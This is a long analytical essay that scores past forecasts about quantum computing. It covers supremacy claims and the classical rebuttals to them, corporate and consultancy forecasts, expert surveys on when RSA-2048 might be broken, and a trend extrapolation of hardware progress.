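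Google's Sycamore processor ran randomly chosen gates on 53 qubits, then measured the qubits to produce a string of 53 bits. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task, called random circuit sampling, is to produce strings with approximately the right probabilities. Nobody needs the strings, but theorists have good reasons to think that ordinary computers struggle with this task. Sycamore took 200 seconds, and Google estimated that the best classical method would take 10,000 years.

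IBM soon answered that a different method could perform the same task in about two and a half days on the Summit supercomputer (PostQuantum, *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims*, 2026). That estimate reduced the claimed speedup to about a thousandfold. According to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), later classical methods took days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), then hours, then minutes. Eventually a classical program produced better samples than Sycamore in less time. Google's estimate of 10,000 years applied only to one particular algorithm, so it didn't rule out faster ones.

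The classical programs also only had to match a low score. The usual quality score for this task averages 1 for a perfect sampler and 0 for one that outputs uniformly random strings, and Sycamore scored about 0.002. A classical program could therefore match Sycamore's score by doing a small fraction of the full calculation. This shortcut becomes less useful as gate errors fall, so newer sampling experiments are harder to match.

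With the methods available in 2019, Google's Sycamore was faster than any classical computer, even by IBM's estimate. With today's methods it isn't, so whether Google had won the race depends on the date of the comparison. Later advances can't change whether a hardware target was met, such as the 1,121 qubits on IBM's Condor chip.

### Why classical methods keep catching up

Many later experiments measure an average property, such as the magnetisation of a simulated magnet, instead of sampling strings. Physicists used to judge how hard these experiments were to simulate mainly by how entangled the qubits became, meaning how strongly their states depended on one another. Schuster and Elben (2026) explain why that was misleading in *Probing the classical complexity of quantum dynamics experiments*. Newer classical methods track small groups of qubits and discard most of the information spread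 across large ones. This works because a local property often depends very little on the discarded information, even if the full quantum state is too complicated to simulate.

Schuster and Elben measure this by how large a group of qubits the calculation has to follow. In their simulations, an easy case needed groups of about 4 qubits and a hard one about 8, and the classical computing resources required typically grow exponentially with that number. They also describe how to estimate the group size on the quantum computer itself, by disturbing the qubits and seeing how much the answer changes. An experimenter could use this to look for problems that these classical methods can't solve, though other classical methods might still solve them.

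Classical methods have undermined several claims of useful quantum computation, including IBM's 127-qubit "quantum utility" experiment of 2023. *Captured weight and boundary leakage bound the error of sample-based spectral functions* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Ouyang, Chi and Chan reproduced a 120-qubit simulation of interacting electrons with a classical calculation that was faster and more accurate than the quantum run.

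D-Wave's claim is still in dispute. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used the company's annealers to simulate magnets with disordered interactions. Their paper, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, concluded that the machines could "answer questions of practical importance that classical computers cannot". D-Wave estimated that a classical computer would need a million years. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in March that the physicists Mauron and Carleo had tackled the same problem in three days with four GPUs. Tindall, Stoudenmire and colleagues (2025) used another classical method in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*. It was more accurate than D-Wave's hardware on two kinds of lattice and about as accurate on a third, according to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026).

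D-Wave replied in *Comment on* (2025) that Tindall's group had reproduced only a small subset of its results, which narrowed the claim without overturning it. The argument resumed in May 2026, when researchers reproduced several of the lattices on standard equipment, in some cases a laptop, according to ForkLog. D-Wave objected that they had left out its hardest cases, which Quantum Computing Report's *D-Wave systematically rebuts Flatiron claims reaffirming beyond classical simulation milestones* lists as the most densely connected lattices, the largest three-dimensional ones and the most strongly interacting magnets.

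Both sides can be right. D-Wave may still be ahead on those cases, but that is a much smaller claim than its original one. Daniel Lidar, a physicist who has worked with D-Wave, told Physics World that the arms race would continue and that the quantum win would become "more and more indisputable", but so far D-Wave's lead has shrunk.

### The five-year commercial forecast of 2017

In March 2017, Google researchers Mohseni, Read and colleagues (2017) also argued in *Commercialize Quantum Technologies in Five Years*, a commentary in *Nature*, that small quantum devices could bring commercial returns within about five years, even without full error correction. They suggested that the devices could improve machine learning and help with online pricing, warehouse automation and self-driving cars. The press took this as a firm commitment. *The Race to Sell True Quantum Computers Begins Before They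 Really Exist* (2017) opened with the claim that Google would produce a viable quantum computer within five years.

By March 2022, several companies were selling time on quantum computers over the internet, so in one sense the technology was commercial. But buyers were mostly paying to experiment. No one had shown a quantum computer doing any of the suggested jobs better than an ordinary one. The paper used the word "could" and gave no probabilities, so its predictions can't be given a Brier score, but the returns it forecast for users did not arrive on time.

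Hartmut Neven, a co-author of the first forecast, made a similar one eight years later, in February 2025. OODA Loop's *Google says commercial quantum computing applications arriving within five years* quotes him as optimistic about seeing applications "that are possible only on quantum computers" within five years, or by early 2030. This is a stricter criterion than commercial returns, but the predicted wait is the same length as in the first forecast.

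Masoud Mohseni, the commentary's lead author, has since left Google and led a 51-author paper on the obstacles to building a machine with a million qubits. Hagar, in *Fifty-one Quantum Scientists Just Admitted*, summarises the version of March 2026. At the current pace, Mohseni and the other authors think the million-qubit goal is several decades away. They describe several problems that get worse with size:

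- The worst tenth of qubits lose their energy 30 to 100 times faster than a bell curve fitted to the rest would suggest.
- A hundred-qubit machine needs recalibrating about once a day, which can take two hours. With a thousand qubits, the recalibration would never catch up.
- The classical electronics that interpret error checks take about 60 microseconds, when chemistry applications would allow between 5 and 20.

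Hagar, a philosopher and a critic of the field's promises, goes too far in reading the paper as an admission that the industry is a generation behind schedule. The paper describes a useful machine as possible between 2030 and 2035 if companies rebuild their manufacturing along the lines of the semiconductor industry. It also doesn't retract the commentary, which was about small machines. But it makes the small machines' failure to earn money more serious, because the large ones that might replace them are so hard to build.

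### Boston Consulting Group's market forecast

In 2021, the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected quantum computing to create $5 billion to $10 billion of value within three to five years if the hardware improved as fast as its makers promised. In 2024, Bobier, Langione and colleagues at BCG called the firm's near-term assumptions "optimistic" and cut the figure to between $100 million and $500 million a year until about 2030. They found that quantum computers still offered no tangible advantage in business or science.

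BCG gave two reasons. The first was that technical progress had been too slow, in both hardware and algorithms. Circuits of more than 30 qubits had reached at best 99.5% fidelity per gate, while most valuable uses needed 10,000 to 20,000 gates. At 99.5%, the chance of running even 1,000 gates without an error is below 1%. The second was that classical computing had improved more than BCG expected. AI in particular had produced good approximate answers to scientific problems that BCG had assigned to quantum computers in 2021.

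BCG kept its long-range forecast of $450 billion to $850 billion of value by 2040. It argued that error correction had arrived sooner than most experts expected in 2021, and that most of the value had always depended on it. This argument is reasonable about hardware, but it doesn't address the second reason for the miss. If AI and better algorithms took away some of the early uses, they may take away later ones too. In Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment*, the astrophysicist Adam Becker found such confident estimates hard to take seriously. Alaina Green, a physicist quoted in the article, said that people had long looked for other algorithms like Shor's and hadn't found any.

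BCG also kept its forecast that makers of quantum hardware and software would sell $1 billion to $2 billion a year by 2030, several times what it now expected users to gain. Sales can exceed users' gains because governments place more than half of the orders and companies pay for trials, so sales are poor evidence that the machines are useful.

### IBM's goal for 2026

In November 2024, IBM's Jay Gambetta predicted quantum advantage within two years, "But only if HPC [high-performance computing] and quantum communities work together", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM’s quantum breakthrough arrives at CES 2026* (2026). A year later, in an announcement reposted by SemiWiki, IBM made this a goal for the end of 2026 and said it expected the wider research community to confirm the first cases by then. Outside confirmation is a better resolution criterion than most, since it doesn't leave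 the judgement to IBM. IBM and several partners also launched a public tracker where anyone can post a claim of quantum advantage or a classical computing result that challenges one.

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced such a case, and Gambetta declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Their experiment addressed an old difficulty with sampling, which is that if no classical computer can simulate a circuit, none can check its output either. The team began with a circuit of Clifford gates, which ordinary computers simulate easily. They used extra qubits to detect errors and kept only about one run in 1,700. They could then measure how faithfully the machine ran this circuit. To make the circuit hard to simulate, they added T gates, but only where they would not disturb the error checks. This let them put a lower limit on the fidelity of the hard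 circuit too.

Programmers using classical computers responded within weeks. The table summarizes the exchange and includes an earlier circuit without T gates. A perfect result has a fidelity of 1.

| IBM circuit | Quantum result | Classical reply |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | 1,950 seconds, fidelity about 0.37 | 1,265 seconds on 8 GPUs, exact method |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 16 minutes, fidelity at least 0.284 | Projected 11 minutes on 256 GPUs |
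| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 870 seconds, fidelity at least 0.349 | 864 seconds on 8 GPUs, fidelity at least 0.908 |
| 64 qubits, 35 T gates in the first half | Fidelity at least 0.162 | None by November 2026 |

IBM's team had estimated that the first circuit could take a classical computer up to 10²⁵ seconds, or about 300 quadrillion years. Qiu and colleagues did it in 21 minutes. They noticed that the circuit's qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were fair coin flips, which left only the other half to calculate.

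The circuit in the July announcement had a different weakness. Its qubits formed a line with open ends, so Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, could simulate it along the line instead of forward in time, which took far less memory. They calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published outputs in 37 minutes. They estimated that producing samples as good as IBM's would take 11 minutes, the figure shown in the table.

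IBM joined the ends into a ring, which defeated that method. Qiu and colleagues then found that the error checks allowed almost no T gates early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and T gates near the end make a circuit only slightly harder to simulate classically. The design that made the result checkable therefore also made it easier to simulate. IBM's latest version has more early T gates, and their methods can't simulate it, but its guaranteed fidelity is less than half that of the previous version.

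IBM announced two other claims on the same day, both about simulations of materials. IBM and the Israeli software company Qedma modelled a magnet on up to 74 qubits. IBM and Milan-based Algorithmiq simulated an irregular material, and after eight months on the tracker, no classical method had matched their simulation across the full range of the problem. PostQuantum's Marin Ivezic points out that Algorithmiq's estimate has no error bound, and that Qedma's hardest runs rely on an extrapolation that could be biased. The Qedma team reproduced some of its 51-qubit results on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, which makes a fault specific to IBM's hardware less likely.

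Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, considers IBM's goal "generally accepted as met", which is too generous if the criterion is outside confirmation. When IBM made its announcement, the tracker still listed all three claims as candidates, and the first two versions of the claim with the strongest guarantee no longer stand. The surviving claims could still be confirmed before the end of December, but Ivezic notes that even then, none of them would be a commercially useful speedup.

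Gambetta's next target is to show an impact on industry by 2028, again provided that the quantum and classical communities collaborate. That condition will make it hard to count a miss as a failed prediction, because IBM could always blame a lack of collaboration.

### Aaronson's defence of noisy machines

In a July 2026 preprint, *The NISQ Trap*, Hagar argues that classical methods have undone every flagship demonstration but one within eighteen months. NISQ stands for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", meaning today's machines without full error correction. Hagar's explanation is that classical algorithms can compress the circuits that are simple enough for a noisy machine to run well.

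The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that no current classical method comes close to simulating the best sampling experiments, in which Google and Quantinuum ran deep random circuits on about 100 qubits. Quantinuum's gates are accurate enough to avoid the tiny quality score that Sycamore had, so the shortcut that helped to beat Sycamore would save much less work. Aaronson also cites the experiment that Hagar allows as an exception, in which Google studied how disturbances spread through a quantum system.

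Aaronson's other example is the best current evidence that quantum computers are becoming useful to scientists. It involves the Fermi-Hubbard model, which describes electrons hopping between sites and repelling one another. Classical computers can simulate the model fairly easily in one dimension, but two dimensions are much harder. Aaronson writes that the best available estimates of some quantities in the two-dimensional version now apparently come from quantum computers built by Quantinuum and Google. Given what happened to earlier simulations, this lead may not last.

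Hagar and Aaronson disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both think that lasting advantage requires fault tolerance. Hagar objects that experimenters infer the quality of the largest sampling runs from smaller circuits, and Aaronson agrees that nobody can check those samples directly. But Aaronson thinks the purpose of a supremacy experiment was to show that quantum speedups are real, so that researchers could move on to useful problems. By that standard the experiments succeeded, and a later, faster simulation of Sycamore doesn't change what physicists learned from the original experiment.

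This defence does not support the commercial forecasts. In the comments on the post, Aaronson wrote that commercial usefulness "simply isn't there yet at all" and compared the field to heavier-than-air flight in 1906. A commenter, Vladimir, objected that a working aeroplane had obvious uses, whereas it was unclear whether even an error-free quantum computer could solve the chemistry problems its supporters mention most often. Aaronson replied that chemists they trusted ranged from cautiously excited to very excited, partly because chemists also care about reaction rates, which depend on how a system changes over time.

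## Expert surveys and personal odds on code-breaking

Companies rarely attach probabilities to their dates, but experts give them in some surveys. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation for the financial industry, commissions the longest-running survey on code-breaking. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of evolutionQ have questioned a panel of quantum computing experts for it every year since 2019. EvolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks, so it benefits commercially if the threat seems close.

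The main question throughout has been how likely it is that someone will build a machine that can break RSA-2048 within a day. Experts estimate this chance for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

### From seven answers to two averages

The experts choose one of seven probability ranges: below 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 30%, 30% to 70% (labeled "about 50%" on the form), 70% to 95%, 95% to 99%, or above 99%. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 report, Mosca and Piani defend the unequal widths by arguing that, for someone managing a serious risk, a rise from below 1% to a few percent matters more than a rise from just under 30% to just over it.

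Mosca and Piani then calculate two averages, one from the top of each expert's range and one from the bottom. They call the high average "optimistic" because it implies the machine will arrive sooner. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objects in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, a mailing-list thread, that an early machine is good news for the people building it but bad for security. The labels "high" and "low" avoid this ambiguity.

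For the ten-year question in 2024, 4 experts chose a probability below 1%, 11 chose 1% to 5%, 7 chose 5% to 30%, 5 chose 30% to 70%, 3 chose 70% to 95%, 2 chose 95% to 99%, and none chose above 99%. Averaging the top of each expert's range gives about 34%, and averaging the bottom gives 19%. A few high answers pull the average up. The five highest account for 44% of the total behind the 34% figure, while the median answer was 5% to 30%.

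*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2023) contain the same kind of counts, so anyone can recalculate the averages. The later reports plot the results from 2019 to 2021 without stating the averages as numbers. But the high averages in 2024 were the highest in the series up to then, so those from the early editions cannot exceed them. The institute's summary of the 2025 edition contains no five-year figure.

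| Edition | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | By 2035 | Midpoint reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | Varied | 14% at most | 34% at most | – | – |
| 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 23–44% | 2038 |
| 2023 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 23–40% | 2039 |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 23–40% | 2039 |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 28–49% | 2038 |

The last two columns come from drawing straight lines between the survey's time horizons and do not appear in the reports. The "midpoint" is halfway between the low and high averages. Mosca and Piani warn against treating it as a best estimate, but it is good enough to show whether the forecast date is moving.

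### Scoring the windows that have closed

The five-year windows of the 2019 and 2020 surveys have closed, and the 2021 survey's window is closing as 2026 ends. Nobody is known to have built the code-breaking quantum computer, so the panel's average forecast, which was at most 14%, has a Brier score of at most 0.14², or about 0.02, in each window.

That score is weak evidence of skill, even though it is far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Anyone who thought the event unlikely would score well, whatever their reasons. A person who said 0% because they thought quantum computers were impossible would have scored a perfect 0.

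The result also doesn't show whether the panel's low probabilities were correct. Suppose one forecaster gives each five-year window a 1% chance of producing a machine and another gives it 5%. A window without a machine has a 99% chance under the first forecast and a 95% chance under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.04. It would take 73 separate windows in a row without a machine, or 365 years, to favour the first by 20 to 1. The three windows starting from 2019 to 2021 also overlap, so together they provide only one observation, that no machine appeared in about seven years.

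Confident answers are a better test. One expert in 2023 and one in 2024 put the chance of the machine being built within five years at more than 70%. If it isn't built in that time, each expert will get a Brier score of at least 0.49, which will count strongly against them.

In October 2021, more than 600 cybersecurity professionals answered a survey for a vendor of quantum technology. Most of them believed that "advancing technologies" would break longstanding encryption standards within two years, according to Cambridge Quantum's *In Global Survey, Cybersecurity Pros Fear a Surprise Quantum Attack* (2022). That didn't happen. A year after that survey, 36 of the 40 quantum experts on the institute's panel gave a code-breaking quantum computer less than a 5% chance within five years. The vendor's question wasn't limited to quantum computers, but the people who build these machines were clearly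 less alarmed than many of those who have to defend against them.

### Whether the date recedes

People often joke that technologies such as nuclear fusion are always the same number of years away. If that were true of the code-breaking quantum computer, the panel's predicted date would move one year later every year.

Since 2022, the date when the midpoint reaches 50% has stayed within a range of about two years, between 2038 and 2039 in the table. It was about 16 years away in the 2022 and 2023 editions, 15 years away in 2024 and just under 13 in 2025. If the date had moved a year later every year, it would have reached 2041 by now.

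Inside Quantum Technology reported that nearly fifty experts in the 2021 edition of the survey gave a middle estimate of about fifteen years, or around 2036. If that figure is comparable with the later ones, the expected date slipped by about three years between 2021 and 2023 and has since moved nearly two years earlier.

Some of the slip happened because experts changed their minds. One expert told Mosca and Piani in 2023 that the leading type of superconducting qubit would soon "hit a roadblock in scalability". Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a physicist at Saarland University, thought the field was slightly behind schedule because no one had yet made a logical qubit that outperformed its physical qubits. Google's Willow chip achieved this a year later. Changes in the panel probably account for some of the slip too, since the experts who answered every year changed their estimates less.

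One member of the panel had given roughly the same odds every year since 2019, which pushed the date back, and said, "This is intentional." That can be reasonable if the machine depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, because a year without one doesn't change the chance of seeing it in the next ten. But an expert who expects steady engineering progress should raise the ten-year odds as the date approaches, so a receding date is evidence of error only in this second kind of forecast.

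### The jump in the 2025 edition

The institute's latest edition, published in March 2026, has the highest ten-year estimate of the series. Half of the 26 experts chose "about 50%" or higher for the ten-year question, and six chose more than 70%. Mosca and Piani put the chance of a code-breaking machine within fifteen years at 51% to 70% and concluded that the timeline had accelerated.

PostQuantum's Marin Ivezic objects that the panel has become too small and its ranges too wide to support much of a conclusion. He argues that on a panel of 26, two or three people changing their answers can produce a headline. The panel also has no members based in China, although the experts consider China the most likely challenger to North America.

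This objection is partly right. When one of 26 experts moves from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range, the high average rises by 1.5 percentage points, even if that expert's real estimate only went from 29% to 31%. But three such moves add less than 5 points, so a few wavering experts can't explain the whole 15-point rise from 34% to 49%.

Two other effects explain more of the 15-point rise. The ten-year window moved forward by a year, which accounts for nearly 6 points, because the 2024 panel's answers already implied a high average of 40% by 2035. The panel also shrank by six people. If the six most sceptical members of the 2024 panel had left and everyone else had repeated their answers, the high average would have risen to 42%. This is an extreme case, but a much milder version would still matter.

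Some of the increase is probably real. The experts pointed to specific results, including Willow's error correction and a sharp fall in the estimated size of the machine needed. But their answers differ so widely that the average of a random panel of 26 would typically be off by about 7 points. It is reasonable to conclude that in 2025 expert opinion moved towards an earlier date, but not that it moved by 15 points.

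### Mosca's odds of 2015

Before the surveys began, Mosca (2015) published personal odds on breaking RSA-2048 in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, which called a large quantum computer a "medium-term threat." Security writers usually quote the odds as one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the first of these odds will almost certainly score (1/7)², or 0.02. If the year ends without a machine, the chance of one by 2031 also falls. Imagine 14 equally likely futures as Mosca might have seen them in 2015. The machine arrives by 2026 in 2 of them, between 2027 and 2031 in 5, and later or never in the other 7. Ruling out the first 2 leaves 12, of which 5 have a machine by 2031. The chance therefore falls from one in two to 5/12, or about 42%.

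This fall follows from the original odds and the passing of time, without any new information about qubits. Anyone who still quotes "one in two by 2031" in 2027 will therefore be overstating what Mosca's forecast implies. The mistake is easy to make with any forecast that gives a probability by a fixed date.

Mosca's odds also put most of the risk late, with an average chance of about 1.4% a year until 2026 and about 10% a year from 2027 to 2031. The lack of a code-breaking quantum computer so far is therefore weak evidence on whether Mosca was right, and the next five years will be a much harder test. The odds now look high beside those of Mosca's own panel, which gave 5% to 14% by 2029 in its 2024 edition and only 28% to 49% by 2035 in its latest one. A full update would also account for hardware plans such as IBM's Starling, which is due in 2029 with only 200 logical qubits.

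Other people have bet money on their odds. Mattsson (2023), in *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?*, offered the bet in the title, and Bernstein accepted it in April 2023. If the stakes were equal and each expected to profit, Bernstein put the chance of a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 before 2050 above 50%, and Mattsson put it below. The institute's 2022 panel gave averages of 79% to 93% within thirty years, so anyone who trusted the panel should have wanted to take Bernstein's side.

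Bernstein expected the winning event to be a public announcement of the factors, with a plausible claim that a quantum computer had found them. The survey question is harder to settle because it is only about whether someone will build the machine. If a government built one in secret, the experts' forecasts would come true, but no one could score them. In the 2025 survey, most of the 22 experts who commented on covert research thought it could shift the timeline by at least two years.

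### Testing the sceptics

The institute surveys people who work on quantum computing, and few of them think the effort will fail. In 2024, 28 of the 32 respondents put the chance of a code-breaking machine within thirty years at 70% or more. Predictions that such a machine will never work come from outside this group.

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has made some of the most testable predictions about quantum computing. He has argued since the 2000s that engineers cannot push noise low enough for quantum supremacy, and that good error-correcting codes would need even lower noise. If he is right, efforts to reduce noise to these levels should fail on small machines, long before anyone tries to break RSA.

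Experimental results have counted against this prediction. Kalai and colleagues questioned the data behind Google's 2019 supremacy claim, and classical programs later outperformed the machine used for it. But faster classical programs don't show that the noise was too high, and newer sampling experiments have much lower error rates. The error correction results are harder to dismiss because larger codes reduced the logical error rate on another team's neutral-atom machine as well as on Google's Willow chip. A flaw in Google's data could not explain both results.

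The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov, of the University of Montpellier, made a broader argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Describing the state of a thousand qubits takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, continuous amplitudes. Dyakonov asked whether anyone could ever control so many quantities and answered, "No, never." The usual reply is that engineers control a few operations on one or two qubits at a time, rather than each amplitude, and that error checks turn small continuous errors into discrete ones that they can correct. This has worked on Willow for a single logical qubit, which weakens Dyakonov's argument but doesn't refute it for a thousand.

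Dyakonov's "never" has no deadline, so only a working machine could prove it wrong. In the same article, he expected no useful quantum computer in the foreseeable future, while more hopeful experts were saying five to ten years. Eight years later, his forecast has held up better than the Google researchers' five-year commercial forecast, although his reasoning has fared worse than his prediction. His timing could stay accurate for a long time even if a useful quantum computer is possible.

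According to Preskill's (2025) slides for the Q2B industry conference, today's quantum computers can perform thousands of two-qubit operations, while the field wants machines that can perform billions or trillions. Experiments have not ruled out an unknown source of error appearing somewhere in between.

Craig Gidney of Google, whose estimates of the machine's size appear earlier, argued against the optimists in a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that ordinary errors could be hiding other unpleasant surprises. In one experiment, rare high-energy events such as cosmic rays had kept the error rate from falling below about one in a million until engineers redesigned the chip. The ordinary error rate in Google's surface-code test was about one in a thousand per round, which would have hidden a limit that low.

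Gidney therefore proposed a stricter test. The optimists could say they had proved Kalai wrong when a machine makes about one error in 10¹² basic logical operations, because any unexpected failures would be obvious by then. Gidney put the chance of at least one group reaching this before 2030 at more than 90%. The roadmaps lack forecasts like this, which combine a measurable criterion, a deadline and a probability. If no group meets the test by then, the forecast's Brier score will be at least 0.81.

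### Aaronson's change of view

Scott Aaronson spent two decades telling people that large quantum computers were not imminent. In November 2025, he called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the US presidential election in November 2028.

Aaronson soon explained that factoring 15 fault-tolerantly would be enough, which would be an important milestone but would pose no danger to RSA-2048. In *Quantum Investment Bros*, he also used "live possibility" in a weaker sense than the phrase suggests, to mean little more than not being confident that the event wouldn't happen.

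By then investors in IonQ had used Aaronson's remark about factoring 15, to which he had attached no probability, to promote the company's shares on Twitter. They called it a "MAJOR capitulation" by a sceptic and said the timeline fitted only IonQ's roadmap. Aaronson had mentioned IonQ only in connection with a company it had recently bought, and he thought IonQ's hardware lagged well behind that of Quantinuum, its direct competitor.

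Aaronson stated his view more usefully elsewhere in the same post. He thought it unwarranted to be nearly certain either that quantum computers would break 2048-bit cryptography within three to five years or that today's vulnerable systems would be safe for five. Someone who put the chance of a break at 10% could agree with both points. That estimate falls within the 5% to 14% range that the institute's panel gave in 2024 for a five-year window, so Aaronson's supposed capitulation left him close to ordinary expert opinion.

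When people asked Aaronson why he had reversed a decade-old judgement, he liked a friend's paraphrase, "A decade ago you said you were 35. Now you say you're 45." A forecaster can keep the same date and still sound more alarmed each year as it gets closer. The panel's date, for example, stayed near 2038 while the wait shortened. But Aaronson also pointed to progress in hardware. In December 2025 he wrote that several kinds of hardware had reached two-qubit gate fidelities above 99.9%, and that this was a reason to take companies' roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 more seriously.

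In *Before we start on quantum*, Aaronson (2026) compared the experience to being asked about wolves every week for twenty years, finally seeing one, and being accused of crying wolf. Some critics had pointed out that 15 was still the largest number Shor's algorithm had factored. Aaronson thought this was like dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't yet produced even a small nuclear explosion. The comparison is fair if a programme's components are improving, since the largest number factored may stay tiny until error correction works and then grow quickly. But the same argument could be used to defend a programme that was going to fail, so its strength depends on the evidence on gate errors and logical qubits.

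Aaronson also expects researchers to stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real cryptosystems, and thinks some may have stopped already. If so, forecasters outside governments and the leading companies will be working from outdated figures and will tend to predict code-breaking later than it happens.

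## Extrapolating the trend in quantum hardware

Besides asking experts, forecasters can estimate a date by measuring how fast the hardware has improved and assuming that rate will continue. Sevilla and Riedel (2020) did this in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, early enough that we can begin to check the result. They were partly reacting to bold claims in the media about when quantum computers would threaten encryption, and wanted the people making those claims to acknowledge assuming faster progress than the trend showed.

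### From 52 machines to two trend lines

Sevilla and Riedel collected data on 52 systems from 2003 to mid-2020 whose makers had reported qubit counts. They also had gate errors for 40 of these. They based their forecast on 39 data points for superconducting machines from 2007 onwards, because that technology had the most data and most people considered it the front-runner.

They then kept only the record-setting machines, those with more qubits or a lower gate error than any before them. They fitted a straight line to each set of records on a logarithmic scale, assuming the same percentage improvement every year. Extending the two lines gave a predicted number of qubits and gate error for any future date.

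To see how much the predicted dates depended on particular machines, they used bootstrapping. They drew 39 data points at random from their 39, putting each one back after drawing it, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. Then they found the records in this sample, refitted both lines and noted the predicted dates. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 90% of the dates as their interval. This interval reflects uncertainty about the past trend but not the chance that the trend will change.

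Sevilla and Riedel called their model optimistic in three ways. It uses only the best reported values. It ignores how the qubits are connected and any trade-off between their number and quality. They found such a trade-off with 98.8% confidence across all technologies, but with only 84.5% confidence for superconducting machines alone. Finally, the model assumes that exponential improvement continues, which they thought especially doubtful for gate errors. Once errors are below the threshold, engineers may gain more by adding qubits than by improving each gate.

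### Generalized logical qubits

To combine the two trends, Sevilla and Riedel defined an index called the generalized logical qubit. It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support, and it allows fractions, so it can rate machines too small to support even one:

N_L = N_P × [4 log(√10 p_P/p_L) / log(p_th/p_P) + 1]^−2

N_L is the number of generalized logical qubits, and N_P is the number of physical qubits. p_P is the gate error, and p_th is the error threshold, which the paper sets at 10⁻² (1%). p_L is the acceptable error rate for a logical qubit, which the paper sets at 10⁻¹⁸, a standard for very long computations.

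The formula comes from the surface code's error scaling, which they write as √10 p_P (p_P/p_th)^((d−1)/2), where d is the code distance and the constant √10 reflects details of the code. Setting this equal to p_L and solving for d gives the distance required. Their layout takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits per logical qubit, about twice as many as the more compact layout described earlier. The expression in square brackets is 2d − 1, so raising it to the power −2 divides the number of physical qubits by the number that each logical qubit needs.

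The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit rises steeply as the gate error nears the threshold. The formula gives 900 at an error of 0.01%, about 4,000 at 0.1%, and about 47,000 at 0.5%. At 1% or above the index is undefined, so Sevilla and Riedel could calculate it for only 12 of their machines.

The extrapolation used two milestones. The first was one generalized logical qubit, which represented proof-of-concept fault tolerance. The second was 4,100, about the number of logical qubits that published versions of Shor's algorithm needed to break RSA-2048.

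### The predicted dates

The model's 90% interval for proof-of-concept fault tolerance ran from early 2026 to early 2033, with a median of early 2030. Its interval for breaking RSA-2048 ran from mid-2039 to mid-2058, with a median of early 2050. The abstract gives less than a 5% chance of proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026, which matches the first interval. The conclusion has 2024 instead, which may be left over from an earlier draft.

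Sevilla and Riedel presented these figures only as a starting point, not as their personal odds. Still, the figures are far below those from the expert surveys. The model gives less than a 5% chance of a code-breaking machine by 2039, while Mosca and Piani's latest panel gives 28% to 49% by 2035.

Part of the gap arises because code-breaking now requires fewer qubits than it used to. At a gate error of 0.1%, the million physical qubits in Gidney's 2025 paper amount to only about 250 generalized logical qubits. If we interpolate between the model's two milestones, a target of 250 moves its median date from 2050 to about 2043 and the early end of its interval from 2039 to about 2035. The panel is still much more optimistic, so its members must expect hardware to improve faster than it did before 2020.

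### Two verdicts on the first milestone

The deadline in the abstract has passed, so we can score the forecast. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits and a gate error of about 0.3%. Using base-10 logarithms, the numerator is log(√10 × 0.003/10⁻¹⁸) = 15.98 and the denominator is log(0.01/0.003) = 0.523. Their ratio is 30.6, and multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives about 123. Squaring this gives about 15,200 physical qubits per logical qubit, so Willow has 105/15,200, or about 0.007, generalized logical qubits.

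By this criterion Willow was less than a hundredth of the way to the milestone. But Willow is also the chip that demonstrated error correction below the threshold in 2024, which many people would call proof-of-concept fault tolerance. If we treat the forecast as a 5% chance of success before 2026, the choice of criterion decides its Brier score:

- If the milestone is one generalized logical qubit, it did not happen in time, and the score is 0.05², or 0.0025.
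- If the milestone is error correction below the threshold, it happened, and the score is 0.95², or about 0.90, close to the worst possible.

Using the date in the conclusion would avoid the problem. Google's result came after the start of 2024, so a forecast of 5% before 2024 scores 0.0025 either way.

Sevilla and Riedel were right by the criterion they wrote down in advance, which is the fairer one to use. But that criterion was a poor match for the words "proof-of-concept", because it required a logical qubit good enough for a far longer computation than any proof of concept needs. They wrote that the exact value of p_L was not very important because the result depends on it only logarithmically, but it matters a great deal for the first milestone. If p_L is one error in a thousand instead of one in 10¹⁸, the same formula gives Willow about 1.5 generalized logical qubits, and the milestone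 has been reached.

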